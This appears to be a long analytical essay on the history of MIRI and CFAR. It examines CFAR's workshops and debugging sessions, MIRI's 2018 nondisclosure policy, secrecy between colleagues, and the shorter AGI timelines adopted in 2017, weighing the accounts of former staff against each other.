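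Taylor is the best-documented example. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* she writes that she didn't mind an unusual ideology as long as it was reasonable, or the conclusion that a rare form of research might matter a great deal. She joined MIRI in 2015, and by the end of 2016 she had written or co-written three of its best-known results, which is very fast for theoretical work. Her speed was partly due to her unusual strength as a researcher, but the community led her to the subject, and hardly anywhere else would have paid her to work on it.

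### Who the route favoured

Salamon has since become one of the sharper critics of how CFAR chose people. In CFAR's December 2025 post, she wrote that she was frightened about AI throughout those years, and that this fear determined which guests interested her. She looked for people who might do good work on AI safety, by which she meant people with mathematical or programming ability who were also "thinking in MIRI-ish ways". She also looked for likely donors and organisers. She was less interested in people with unfamiliar ways of doing research, who might have taught CFAR something, because she was too tired to care. Other leaders judged people similarly, and the alumni community narrowed accordingly. She contrasts that community with the readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong. She remembers those readers arguing deeply between 2007 and 2011 without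 becoming a school of thought.

She wrote this in hindsight, after changing her mind and while raising money for a new approach. But she is describing her own conduct, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, reached a similar view. Commenting on CFAR's earlier announcement, he said the old events were often very helpful, including to him, but also "not infrequently damaging" to how people reasoned in groups. He thought CFAR had not done nearly enough to let newcomers help write the group's account of what it was doing.

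Every research group prefers people who find its questions interesting, but in a field like topology, independent referees also review the group's papers. MIRI had few such readers even before it stopped publishing, so it depended more than most groups on its own staff to raise objections. It most needed to hear the objection about deep learning that Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised in 2016, but staff selected partly for thinking as MIRI did were unlikely to press it very hard.

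AIRCS somewhat weakens this criticism. It admitted people from outside the community, and the 2017 programme could use engineers, so the pool of potential recruits grew. But staff also judged how well each guest fitted the culture, and hoped that guests would adopt some of it. Outsiders who accepted a job after several days of this would have been closer to the culture by the time they started work.

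### What debugging was for

Debugging begins with something a person wants to change, such as putting off a difficult proof. The helper asks questions and may suggest a technique. Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, compared the helper's job to a midwife's, because the aim is to help people work through their own problem rather than do something to them.

Goal factoring is one of the simpler techniques. A student who has applied to medical school lists what she hopes to get from it, perhaps a secure income, her parents' respect and a chance to help sick people. She then looks for the best way to get each one separately. If a different job would provide the income and the chance to help, only her parents' respect still depends on medical school. She can then decide whether that is worth years of training and plan accordingly.

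It is easy to see why people thought this would improve research. A theorist can lose a year to an idea that he is afraid to test, or choose an easy problem because the important one makes him feel stupid. He can't rely on an experiment to reveal the mistake, but a colleague who asks when he last tried to find a flaw in the idea might save him months. CFAR had a similar hope for its training as a whole. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety by helping people reason more rigorously about the problem, without promoting any existing view of it.

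In practice, some sessions pushed people towards a particular view. Salamon led many people through "internal double crux" on existential risk. In this exercise, one person takes both sides of an inner conflict and tries to bring them to agreement. She recalls that it often caused strong reactions, as people felt for the first time that everyone might die. Those reactions may have been an honest response to the evidence, but the exercise was still closer to motivating people than to teaching them to reason, and the motivation suited the organisation that was hiring.

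Debugging depends on candour, which is risky when the helper has power over the other person's job. A researcher who has begun to think that a project is hopeless may hide this from his boss, in which case the session achieves nothing. If he admits it, the two of them may spend an hour treating a sensible doubt about the research as an emotional block. The boss's suggestions will also sound much like instructions. Taylor's complaint about this arrangement, that people with more standing mostly debugged people with less, would hold even if every helper meant well.

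### PhoenixFriend's comment

The most serious account of debugging at work came from a comment on Taylor's post, written under the name PhoenixFriend by a current or former CFAR employee who feared retribution. PhoenixFriend wrote that junior staff could hardly avoid sessions with Salamon and other leaders, while leaders could easily avoid being debugged. The comment alleged that Salamon sometimes described what she did as "implanting an engine of desperation", and that it harmed people, although some seemed to find a deeper kind of motivation.

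According to this account, other rules applied just as unevenly. Colleagues treated a junior employee who refused to use double crux as intellectually dishonest, but a leader could refuse without penalty. CFAR also required staff to take part in circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what they are feeling and noticing about one another in the moment. PhoenixFriend concluded that ordinary employees found it hard to keep their minds private, and also alleged drug use among the leaders and several psychotic episodes among people around the two organisations. The staff who replied either denied these allegations or did not recognise them.

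Tyre found the description of debugging false, or at least far too general. He could refuse a session with Salamon and sometimes did. They had a deep conversation of this kind about once every four months, usually because he wanted one, and occasionally he debugged her. He also objected to the term "rank-and-file", because CFAR never had more than ten or eleven people and whoever led one project might assist on the next.

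Duncan Sabien, who ran the main workshops for about two of his three years at CFAR, was less dismissive. He remembered fewer than five sessions with anyone junior to him, none of which he had pushed for, and he rejected outright a claim that leaders manipulated staff by casting them as characters in stories. But the complaint about debugging did not surprise him, and he confirmed the one about circling from his own experience. After CFAR added several new employees to what had been a close group, he stayed away from the circling sessions for months, until he was told that attendance was part of the job.

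Salamon conceded the most in her reply. She recalled at least three colleagues who had more or less had to accept frequent debugging, because their jobs or regular meetings were expected to include it, and she thought this was clearly wrong. She said many others had mostly not experienced this, and she believed it was more common in the early years. She was sure she had never talked about implanting desperation, though she had discussed getting in touch with a "quiet desperation" that people already felt. She accepted that staff had been under pressure to defer to her. She wrote that in future she would avoid extensive debugging by anyone with direct power over the person being debugged.

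These replies differ much more on how common the practice was than on whether it happened. Three people is a large number in an organisation that never employed more than eleven at once. Tyre's good experience and PhoenixFriend's bad one are compatible, particularly if Salamon treated people differently or they worked there at different times. Salamon thought she knew who PhoenixFriend was, and believed that the writer was sincerely describing real experiences but generalising too far from them. She also offered to help anyone trustworthy who wanted to survey past and present staff anonymously, which would show how common the practice was better than more comments would.

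Tyre wrote that early on he had been too willing to defer to Salamon, and might make big changes of direction at her suggestion without seeing for himself why they were right. He did not feel much harmed by this, and he pointed out that young people often behave this way around someone they admire. But it matters more for research than most of the accusations do, because if several researchers choose their problems this way, they all rely on one person's judgement, and the group has fewer independent opinions than members.

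All of this concerns CFAR. Sabien, who also worked at MIRI, disliked seeing people lump the two together and said their internal cultures were extremely different.

CFAR's methods most clearly influenced MIRI's hiring through the AIRCS workshops. The staff member who called the workshops an extended interview said that about a quarter of each was circling. He admitted that it could feel callous to spend days in intimate conversation with a guest and then decide rather quickly, in a staff meeting, that the person was not good enough. The staff discussed this tension at the time, and he knew of no guest they had exploited. Unhappy guests mostly felt they had wasted their time.

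Salamon thinks it was a mistake to use circling there, though she also thinks it had great benefits. She wrote that something "pretty powerfully bad" can happen when people open up while trying to please someone with power over them. Circling probably also made it harder for interviewers to learn what candidates really thought, because candidates who wanted the job had good reason to display the feelings about AI that the interviewers seemed to share.

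### Whether the training worked

CFAR asked workshop participants the same survey questions before they attended and again a year later, and published the results in 2015. On average, participants reported modest improvements in areas such as life satisfaction. The survey had no control group, and people often sign up for a course like this when they are dissatisfied, so some would have felt better a year later anyway. The survey was also not designed to show whether anyone did better research. CFAR still relies largely on its staff's judgement, and acknowledged in 2025 that randomised trials had not verified most of its material.

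CFAR seems to have put running workshops ahead of testing its classes. An employee who was there full-time from 2014 to 2016 had the impression that it did more testing before he arrived. In his time, some colleagues argued that better logistics would free up time to develop new material. Logistics did improve, but CFAR used the time to run more programmes. Sabien knew of no substantially new content that CFAR had published in his last year there or in the three years after it, and considered this "really really bad".

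Salamon gave her own explanation in June 2022 in *Comment reply*, a post that she labelled low-quality thoughts. CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. She suspected that it had met the same obstacles as the self-help and human potential movements. Techniques that work are hard to distinguish from those that only feel effective, and CFAR kept or dropped classes largely according to how convinced its staff were. It paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world. MIRI's leaders had the same difficulty when they judged the 2017 programme by whether they felt less confused.

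One reader suggested splitting CFAR in two, with one group inventing techniques and another trying them on scientists, artists or entrepreneurs and reporting back. A former employee warned that casual readers might think these problems easy to fix, when CFAR had attempted something extremely difficult. Perhaps very few suitable people existed, and perhaps the training took ten years to show results, so any short-term test would have missed them.

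Even if CFAR had admitted half its applicants at random and compared the two groups' research some years later, it would have had too few researchers for a good test. If only about one guest in a hundred went on to MIRI, even a thousand guests would have included about ten researchers, and a few talented people in either group could have swamped the effect of a four-day course. So the lack of evidence that CFAR's training improved alignment research doesn't show that it failed to. The evidence that CFAR brought people together is far stronger. Many guests told Salamon that they had made their first friends since college there, and one critic of the workshops thought that networking was their main benefit.

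### CFAR since 2025

CFAR stopped running workshops in 2020 and resumed in November 2025 under Salamon, with a second workshop planned for January 2026 near Austin, Texas. About two-thirds of the content was familiar. Instructors now work very part-time, so that their income and sense of purpose don't depend on CFAR. CFAR says it no longer cites recruitment for AI safety as a reason to fund it, and would rather close than do so again.

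It has also changed the way people help each other. In an exercise called Questing, one guest works on a problem they choose for about ten minutes while a partner helps only as directed, and then they swap. Nobody has to accept a diagnosis from an instructor. Guests at the November workshop rated Questing above every other activity, whereas similar exercises in the past had left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

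Sabien told readers of the announcement that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He thought at least 95% of past guests had had no problem, but that some staff had their own, often undeclared, agendas and would put these ahead of a guest's interests if they saw a use for that person. He gave few details, saying he was not free to give more. Salamon denied that the staff had neglected their duty to guests, and said she had generally told people when she had a purpose such as recruiting for AI safety. Her regrets were about CFAR's effect on how people thought in groups. She was confident enough to reopen, but called the first workshops pilots and reserved the right to stop.

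CFAR announced another workshop for the autumn of 2026. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, published on 3 December, Kingsley and pregreene (2026) invited applications for the next one, to be held in the San Francisco Bay Area in March 2027. They hope it will feel like a small convention for rationality hobbyists.

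## Secrecy between colleagues and towards outsiders

According to Taylor, MIRI told its researchers in 2017 not to ask one another what they were working on. From November 2018 it also withheld most of its results from the public. Neither policy required the other. MIRI's best argument for withholding results was that it would help its researchers think and talk freely, and a ban on questions between colleagues would have worked against that.

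### The policy of November 2018

MIRI announced the policy on 22 November 2018 in a post that several staff wrote and Soares endorsed. MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit for safety, whereas AI researchers routinely post papers on a free public site before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research.

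MIRI was already cautious before the policy. Salamon recalled in the announcement that staff had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, which a supporter later estimated delayed the release by almost six months. The policy mainly changed the default, so that researchers now needed a reason to release a result rather than a reason to withhold it.

Nate Soares gave reasons that build on one another:

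1. Work that makes AI easier to align might also make it more powerful, and it is very hard to tell in advance which ideas will do so.
2. Researchers who know this shy away from new ideas until they have thought through the dangers, and they usually haven't.
3. If they know that nothing they say will leave the room, they think more freely, and the group can judge the danger later.
4. Explaining unfinished work to outsiders takes time that could go into making progress.
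5. Outsiders would gain little from the explanations, because few of them share MIRI's questions and the ideas are still half-formed.

He expected a significant net speed-up in MIRI's research. He said he was describing his own view of the decision and didn't claim that his reasons would persuade every rational person to do the same.

Soares acknowledged in the announcement that he expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them. People elsewhere would miss ideas that could have sped up their own work. MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and remote scholars, and donors would have less to judge it by. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. Soares planned to work hard on recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers,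 but he thought MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full.

### How dangerous the ideas were

Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This guards against hidden errors but makes nothing run faster. If a theory of alignment turned out like that, MIRI would want everyone to have it. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so by itself. A theory of alignment like this might bring AGI closer before anyone could control it.

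The 2017 programme was looking for a general replacement for gradient descent, so nobody could have ruled out that publishing its results would help others build more powerful AI. Instructions for building a system that was both powerful and transparent would also help someone who only wanted a powerful one. As Soares himself pointed out, machine learning researchers weren't using decision theory or logical induction, so the worry is much weaker for those subjects. But the secrecy policy covered most of MIRI's other research as well.

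The danger of publishing also depends on AGI being some way off. If deep learning was already close to producing it, a new theory would have had little time to influence the outcome. Soares accepted this, but MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. That was a sensible hedge, but the sooner MIRI expected AGI, the less it had to fear from publishing, and the more its case for secrecy depended on the claim that closed research goes faster.

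MIRI stopped treating the programme as its main work in 2020, so as far as outsiders can tell, the secrecy protected no breakthrough. The precaution could still have been sensible, because MIRI had to decide on it before knowing how the research would turn out. But the policy also left outsiders with almost no evidence about why the programme failed. Even Soares couldn't say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself.

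MIRI's list of costs didn't include how hidden failures affect which problems other people choose. An EA Forum post, *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, suggests that people are afraid to propose unusual ideas because they imagine MIRI has already tried something and failed without writing it up. The post offers this as a guess about motives. Still, a newcomer who wants to replace gradient descent can't learn from MIRI's attempt which approaches to avoid.

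Fear of speeding up AI doesn't explain every gap in the record. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said this fear was why the organisation had made its research closed by default, but not why it published no full list of its outputs and budgets. Soares also conceded in 2018 that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining MIRI, and that they were making such explanation less of a priority.

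### Whether closed rooms helped people think

MIRI's evidence that researchers censored themselves came from the researchers' own accounts, including Soares's. When MIRI set up closed retreats and closed research rooms, people said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. Soares believed that the ideas they had been avoiding might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

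Other researchers recognised the problem. Commenting on LessWrong on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement, David Manheim said that people in biosecurity similarly avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats, in case they give someone the idea of carrying them out. He thought that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost". Another researcher, who was funded by MIRI but not directly affected by its policy, published nearly everything and didn't pursue ideas that seemed likely to increase the risk. MIRI hoped closed research would prevent this kind of avoidance.

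The inhibition was probably real, but there is little evidence that secrecy relieved it. People at a retreat spend a few days with colleagues, away from email and errands, and any of these conditions could help them think more freely. MIRI acknowledged in 2020 that much of the energy of such retreats presumably came from their novelty and fixed length. A better test would have compared similar retreats with and without a promise of secrecy and checked which group's ideas held up. MIRI reported no such comparison. Freer brainstorming produces more ideas, but a group with few critics may find it harder to discard bad ideas than to come up with new ones.

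The fear that ideas could be dangerous came partly from MIRI's culture. Soares wrote that many insights were potentially dangerous "until proven harmless", a view he based partly on the security mindset that MIRI tried to encourage in its staff. MIRI therefore taught people to distrust their ideas, then used secrecy to let them think without that worry. This was reasonable if the danger was serious, but if it was slight, a calmer group could have had the same freedom without the secrecy.

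For Taylor, secrecy had the opposite effect. She writes in *Occupational Infohazards* that the rules encouraged researchers to be very suspicious of their own and each other's motives. MIRI withheld some mathematics about extortion and about agents that commit in advance to a course of action, citing harms that it mostly didn't specify. The closest thing to support she remembers from MIRI's leaders was a referral to Salamon, who could teach her the psychological side of keeping secrets. She didn't take it up because she didn't trust Salamon to put her interests or MIRI's mission first. Taylor left well before the 2018 announcement, and she describes an office where colleagues couldn't speak openly. Her experience is therefore strong evidence against secrecy between colleagues, but much weaker evidence against keeping research from outsiders while colleagues can discuss anything.

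Soares also thought privacy helped people concentrate, though he didn't consider this a major reason for the policy. He pointed to startup founders who work in secret before they launch, and to early scientific work by people who were solitary or lived far from their peers. Ben Pace, commenting on LessWrong, added the example of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone in the 1940s with giving him the confidence to follow his own questions. Pace thought MIRI's decision was sensible for a group that cared only about research progress, but a very bad way to build a field.

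These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the recluses who succeeded. Larks, reviewing AI safety organisations for 2019, observed that talented teams have often spent years on pointless work "in splendid isolation". Grothendieck also later joined a community of mathematicians who could check his work. Working alone for three years and then publishing for decades is much safer than working alone with no agreed end.

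### Writing for other people

Writing papers takes time away from research, but it can also clarify the ideas, as it did with MIRI's best result. Soares said that MIRI's researchers became less confused as they wrote the logical induction paper. An argument that satisfied two people at a whiteboard may need an extra assumption, which the author discovers when spelling out every step for a stranger. MIRI's researchers could have written equally careful papers for one another, but they had less reason to without outside readers.

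Soares had a better case against academic papers in particular. He knew of no place in AI to publish a result whose only value was making its authors less confused. He apologised for explaining poorly, in some of his own papers, what had puzzled him in the first place. But a group can skip formal papers without keeping its work secret. In a comment on Bensinger's post, Donald Hobson suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that they were safe. Dedicated readers would still read them. Hobson was thinking of people who might join MIRI five years later and needed to see its current work to find out whether they were suited to the subject.

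Soares compared MIRI's unfinished research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who explored electricity and magnetism by experiment and intuition. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's hundreds of pages in a few equations. Soares concluded that practical scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. But Maxwell, by his own account, found the equations by reading Faraday's work. Under MIRI's policy, outsiders could not read the unfinished research, so whoever turned MIRI's intuitions into clear mathematics would have to be someone MIRI had already hired or chosen to trust, which in 2018 meant very few people.

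Buck Shlegeris gave a more careful defence in November 2019. He cited Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who could hardly think of a case, in nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, in which a comment from an unexpected source had changed his organisation's mind. Karnofsky said the valuable criticism came from a few people who followed the work closely. Shlegeris thought the same was true of MIRI. He regretted losing the help of deeply engaged outsiders such as Paul Christiano, who had contributed to MIRI's research, much more than losing casual readers.

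This argument is persuasive about casual readers, but it makes the loss of people like Christiano look worse. Outsiders, including Christiano, had helped write some of MIRI's best-known papers. For a group of about a dozen researchers, two or three knowledgeable outsiders provide a large part of the available criticism. MIRI could have shown them its work in confidence, and Soares mentioned sharing findings with selected groups as an option for the future. But when secrecy is the default, each such exchange requires a special decision.

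Shlegeris also accepted that engaging less with critics made it more likely that MIRI was completely on the wrong track, but he thought the risk was worth taking. He believed the field had no settled standards for judging an argument, so people with different intuitions might do better to work separately until one of them had something that could persuade the others.

A comment on the announcement described a NASA practice that gives this idea some support. Three teams write the same piece of software independently, and the final system uses the majority result when their programs disagree. All the teams will make mistakes, but probably not the same one. Two groups working separately on alignment could protect each other in a similar way. However, NASA's method depends on comparing results, and researchers who never see MIRI's answer can't compare it with their own. They may just repeat MIRI's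 work. A commenter who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights, though he understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial.

A supporter who replied to Larks's review argued that little had changed, because most of academia and industry had ignored MIRI even when it published freely. The few outsiders who engaged, including Christiano, mostly said they couldn't see why the approach would work. The supporter had also found the papers confusing, and understood the thinking behind them only after *Embedded Agency* appeared. This may be accurate for most years, but outside reading mattered most on rare occasions that nobody could have predicted, such as when one expert's review of *Logical Induction* persuaded Open Philanthropy to make a much larger grant.

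### The costs MIRI predicted

MIRI expected to have more trouble raising money, but by 2020 it had no visible trouble. That year it reported about $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. It felt secure enough not to hold a formal fundraiser, but more than two-thirds of this money came from Open Philanthropy and only about a sixth from all the smaller donors together. Larks found it hard to donate in good faith to an organisation that disclosed so little. MIRI's silence might have meant that it had important secrets, that it had failed to produce anything publishable, or that its researchers enjoyed believing in secrets that didn't amount to much.

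Recruitment also held up, helped by the workshops for computer scientists. The effect on quality is harder to assess, because MIRI had fewer chances to try out collaborators and candidates had less of MIRI's work to judge it by.

The predicted speed-up is the hardest to assess. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the 2017 programme partly because it was moving too slowly, a poor result for a policy meant to make research faster. But an open version might have been even slower. MIRI never said how it would measure the gain, or what pace would have shown that the policy wasn't working, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with the forecast.

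The policy can't have started the fall in publications, since the number of papers had already halved in 2017. One participant in the comments collected under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* disagreed with Taylor on other points, including timelines, but shared her sense that MIRI lost something important in about 2017. By then its leaders were putting their effort into private work. The November 2018 announcement made this change public and general, but it was already well under way.

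MIRI might have kept its methods secret and still let people check that it was making progress. Taylor mentions fifteenth- and sixteenth-century mathematicians who kept their techniques secret and used them to win public contests. A rival could set a problem and confirm the answer without learning how the winner had found it. Agent foundations offers fewer chances for such contests than algebra, because much of the work is finding the right question. But MIRI had publicly posed some well-defined problems, and Soares said he had solved the original version of one, the tiling problem. He could have shown a proof to two or three independent mathematicians who promised to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy's advisers had seen logical induction on those terms in 2016.

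Secrecy has since become common at AI companies, for more commercial reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their control over what staff could publish from about 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to take on. MIRI had no product to protect, so its motives were probably less self-interested. But the companies' experience suggests that researchers adapt their choice of problems to the publication rules they expect, whether those rules come from a security mindset or from concern about publicity.

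### The ban on asking colleagues

Taylor writes that the secrecy inside the office followed the leaders' decision that their timelines were shorter in 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she says that many researchers were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on, since anyone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their own work to an executive, who would put them in touch with people doing similar work. In her December post, she identifies the executive as Soares.

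Soares remembered it differently. By his account, the wish for privacy came from researchers, several of whom wanted to do closed research, and there was a long discussion about what this should cover. Everyone accepted that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private. It was less clear whether participants' names should be private too, and whether a team that named its members would expose another team that preferred not to name its own. Soares recalled trying to get people to stop going over the same questions and return to work, and telling them to come to him if they were having trouble.

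Taylor replied that she remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had thought it bad enough to complain about, and said that MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She conceded that not everyone remembered such a policy, though Yudkowsky had not disputed it when they discussed it later. Her complaint suggests that she had some reason to think the rule existed. Soares may still have meant to offer help, which some of his staff may have taken as an order. Nobody has said how long the arrangement lasted or how strictly people followed it.

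If nine of ten researchers describe their work and the tenth declines, everyone knows who has the secret. The rule prevented this, since nobody had to decline if nobody asked. But as Taylor pointed out, it hid only the fact that someone had a secret project. MIRI could have protected the contents just as well by letting people answer "I can't talk about it". She thought published papers would be more useful than a list of people with secrets to anyone trying to learn how to build AI.

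Taylor was right that the rule protected very little. She also inferred that its purpose might have been to control people by keeping them apart, perhaps without anyone intending it. That doesn't follow, because tired people in a long meeting often settle on a clumsy rule. Another commenter had the impression that many researchers liked the secrecy because staying quiet was easier than working out exactly how much they could say. Taylor answered that the policy had been compulsory. Both could be true, since a rule that suits most of a group can still be imposed on the rest.

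### Ten researchers and one coordinator

Such a rule limits communication even in a small group. Ten researchers make 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If they all have to go through one coordinator, there are only ten links, and the coordinator must notice every useful connection among the 45 pairs.

The comparison is a little unfair, because people on the same project can still talk. If the ten work in teams of four, three and three, the teams contain six, three and three pairs, so 12 pairs can talk as before and 33 cannot. Most of those 33 pairs would have had nothing useful to tell each other. If five did, and the coordinator spots three of them, the group loses two useful conversations without anyone knowing.

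Even a very good coordinator would miss some connections between researchers' work. One researcher may be stuck on whether a set of prices with certain properties must exist, while another has just used a fixed-point theorem in a proof about something else. The theorem solves the first researcher's problem, but neither would think to report it to a manager, because the second considers it routine and the first doesn't know he needs it. They would discover the connection over lunch, when one complained about his week. A coordinator could make the match only by understanding both proofs in detail.

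The number of pairs to coordinate grows much faster than the staff. MIRI had about 11 researchers at the end of 2017, or 55 pairs, and 20 in early 2020, or 190 pairs. A full-time coordinator might have kept up for a while, but Soares was also running MIRI and doing his own research.

A coordinator does have one advantage. They know about secret projects that nobody else is allowed to mention, so a good one could introduce two people who would never have thought of talking to each other. MIRI could have had this benefit without the ban by asking Soares to make introductions and leaving everyone free to ask questions.

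### The case for secrecy among colleagues

Several people defended MIRI in the comments on Taylor's October post. One pointed out that such secrecy is normal in military and intelligence work. Staff with security clearances must not discuss a project with colleagues who have no need to know about it, and sometimes must not admit that it exists. Another explained that everyone has some small chance of letting a secret slip, so the risk grows with the number of people who know, and keeping a secret from someone is no insult to their character.

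For example, suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 18% if ten people know the secret, and about a third as high, 6%, if only three do.

Whether that is worth it depends on what those seven could have contributed. Pilots can test a new radar without knowing how it works, because they will notice if it fails, but a flaw in a definition of "agent" stays hidden until someone who understands the definition objects. At MIRI, the people best able to do so were mostly the colleagues whom the rule kept away. Zack Davis, a friend of Taylor's, argued that if MIRI wanted people who took alignment seriously to have an edge over the rest of the world, it needed them to be as productive as possible, and so to talk to each other without asking permission.

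Another commenter argued for setting secrecy rules before there was anything to hide, because by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to work out how to keep it. If the rules cause trouble early on, the group can fix them while little is at stake. This is a good argument for practising secrecy, as offices hold fire drills, but it doesn't justify accepting all the drawbacks of secrecy every working day until then.

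One suggestion would have kept most of the benefit of both approaches. Researchers might all trust one another, trust only the engineers they worked with, and tell the administrative staff nothing about technical matters. All 45 pairs among ten researchers could then still talk freely, and an engineer would need the confidence of only one researcher to be hired. Interns, whom MIRI vetted less thoroughly, could also know less. Even so, the person who suggested this thought that openness inside the organisation was probably better on balance.

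Some of the defences applied only if MIRI was close to building AGI itself. One commenter argued that if an intelligence agency believed this, it would break into MIRI's systems and take everything, so a plan to build AGI independently would require strict secrecy. The commenter also doubted that MIRI could beat a company like DeepMind, especially if MIRI's researchers didn't talk to each other.

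Conjecture, an AI alignment company, later published its secrecy rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* accepts that secrecy can hurt productivity, but argues that people from different organisations can speak more freely if both sides know what they may share and with whom. Staff with written rules don't have to guess, and they can object to a particular clause. Taylor and Soares disagreed afterwards about whether MIRI had had a rule. Complaints about secrecy at MIRI continued for years. *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* lists "how infohazard policies slow down research" among the subjects that Kwa, who worked with Soares, most wanted people to discuss.

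### Living and working together in 2020

When the pandemic closed the Berkeley office in March 2020, many of MIRI's researchers moved to fairly rural areas, where they lived and worked in small groups. At the end of the year, MIRI reported surprisingly large benefits. Research and coordination felt faster, and people got feedback sooner. They put more effort into experiments that could settle an important question and changed direction more often. The biggest change was moving away from the 2017 programme.

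This was MIRI's own impression of an unusual year, with no comparison group, and the people who had enjoyed the arrangement were probably the most eager to describe it. Living somewhere quiet could have helped as much as living together. The new arrangement also wasn't the only cause of the change of direction, since Soares was already disappointed with the programme's concrete results in December 2019.

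Even so, the report fits badly with the idea that researchers do better when they know less about one another's work. People who share a kitchen tend to ask one another how their work is going. The programme's leaders had spent about three years on it, but less than a year into this arrangement they decided that the programme no longer deserved their main effort. MIRI liked the arrangement so much that it considered leaving Berkeley to keep it. Its results remained as closed to the public as before, so if research did speed up, greater openness to outsiders can't have been the reason.

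## Short timelines, urgency and responsibility for the world

When Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the 2017 programme, they thought it was moving too slowly for the time that remained. In early 2017, shortly before the programme began, they had changed their view of how much time that was. MIRI announced the change publicly, and Taylor later described its effects inside the office.

### What changed in early 2017

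*2017 Updates and Strategy*, which MIRI published on 30 April 2017, reported that the organisation's senior staff now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. They gave four main reasons. AI research was attracting more money and excitement, which would bring in more talent. Leading laboratories had made AGI their stated goal, and some were showing signs of profit. The fourth reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest within a few months, using existing techniques and a lot of computing power. MIRI inferred that matching human ability in other areas would take fewer new ideas than it had assumed.

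Only the last reason gives much evidence about how hard AGI is to build, because a field can attract money and talent long before it reaches its goal.

MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, but MIRI announced that on average they gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still left a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by then. Taylor describes shorter timelines in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She writes that a prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, and that leaders thought it would probably take less than 20. Both accounts could be accurate if the leaders' own estimates were shorter than their staff's, since MIRI's average included sceptics like Taylor.

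One person told Taylor that his timelines only ever got shorter, so he had decided to update all at once. That can be good reasoning. Someone might have given AGI by 2030 a 10% chance two years ago and 20% last year, and confidently expect to say 40% next year. If he trusts the evidence he expects to see, he should say 40% now. But if his estimate is rising because he spends more time with worried friends, he is only adopting their opinion sooner. Taylor's account doesn't show which was happening.

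The shift extended beyond Berkeley. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom started a project on what the AI safety community could do if AGI came soon, according to FHI (2017).

### A few people and the whole world

Taylor writes that the shorter timelines "triggered an acceleration of social dynamics". Her main example is the secrecy between colleagues. She also describes pressure on sceptics to change their minds, and a growing sense that little time was left for a very large task. MIRI had to finish a formal theory of friendly AI before the rest of the world combined could build AGI. People explained how such a small group could win by saying its members were "actually trying" and others weren't.

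Taylor points out that this was a claim about psychology. It implied that the group could tell real effort from imitation and could train its members to make more real effort, which made debugging look like part of the research plan. In 2016 or 2017 she asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later clarified that this was some people's plan, but that colleagues usually accepted those who didn't want to change themselves.

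The claim was partly true, because very few people were working on alignment full-time. But people can work on a neglected problem and still do it badly, and a researcher who thinks outsiders aren't really trying has little reason to read their work. Taylor believes that stories about a group's rarity made both MIRI and Leverage more insular, and pushed people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. She accepts such stories only when the group is honest with information, and she thinks her own current work is rare and important. The early quantum physicists were a small group who changed history, but they also published quickly and criticised one another in print, so their high opinion of themselves did less damage.

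Taylor kept noticing ways in which other people fell short of what the alignment problem required, until she felt that solving it was "uniquely my job". She eventually lost this belief.

People who hold this belief confuse the size of the stakes with the size of their own effect on the outcome. Suppose 100 researchers together raise the chance that humanity survives by five percentage points. On average, each adds 0.05 points, or four million lives in expectation (0.0005 × 8 billion people). That is an excellent reason to do the work, but the other 99 researchers still do almost all of it, and one person's bad week changes humanity's chances very little.

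MIRI's official plans left part of the work to other groups. In spring 2017 it was collaborating with DeepMind on a research project and wanted closer ties with OpenAI. That December, MIRI (2017) told donors that it hoped to share its insights with whichever groups were leading AGI development. It also suggested that long-time supporters might consider funding other projects that year, though it knew of no better use for additional money.

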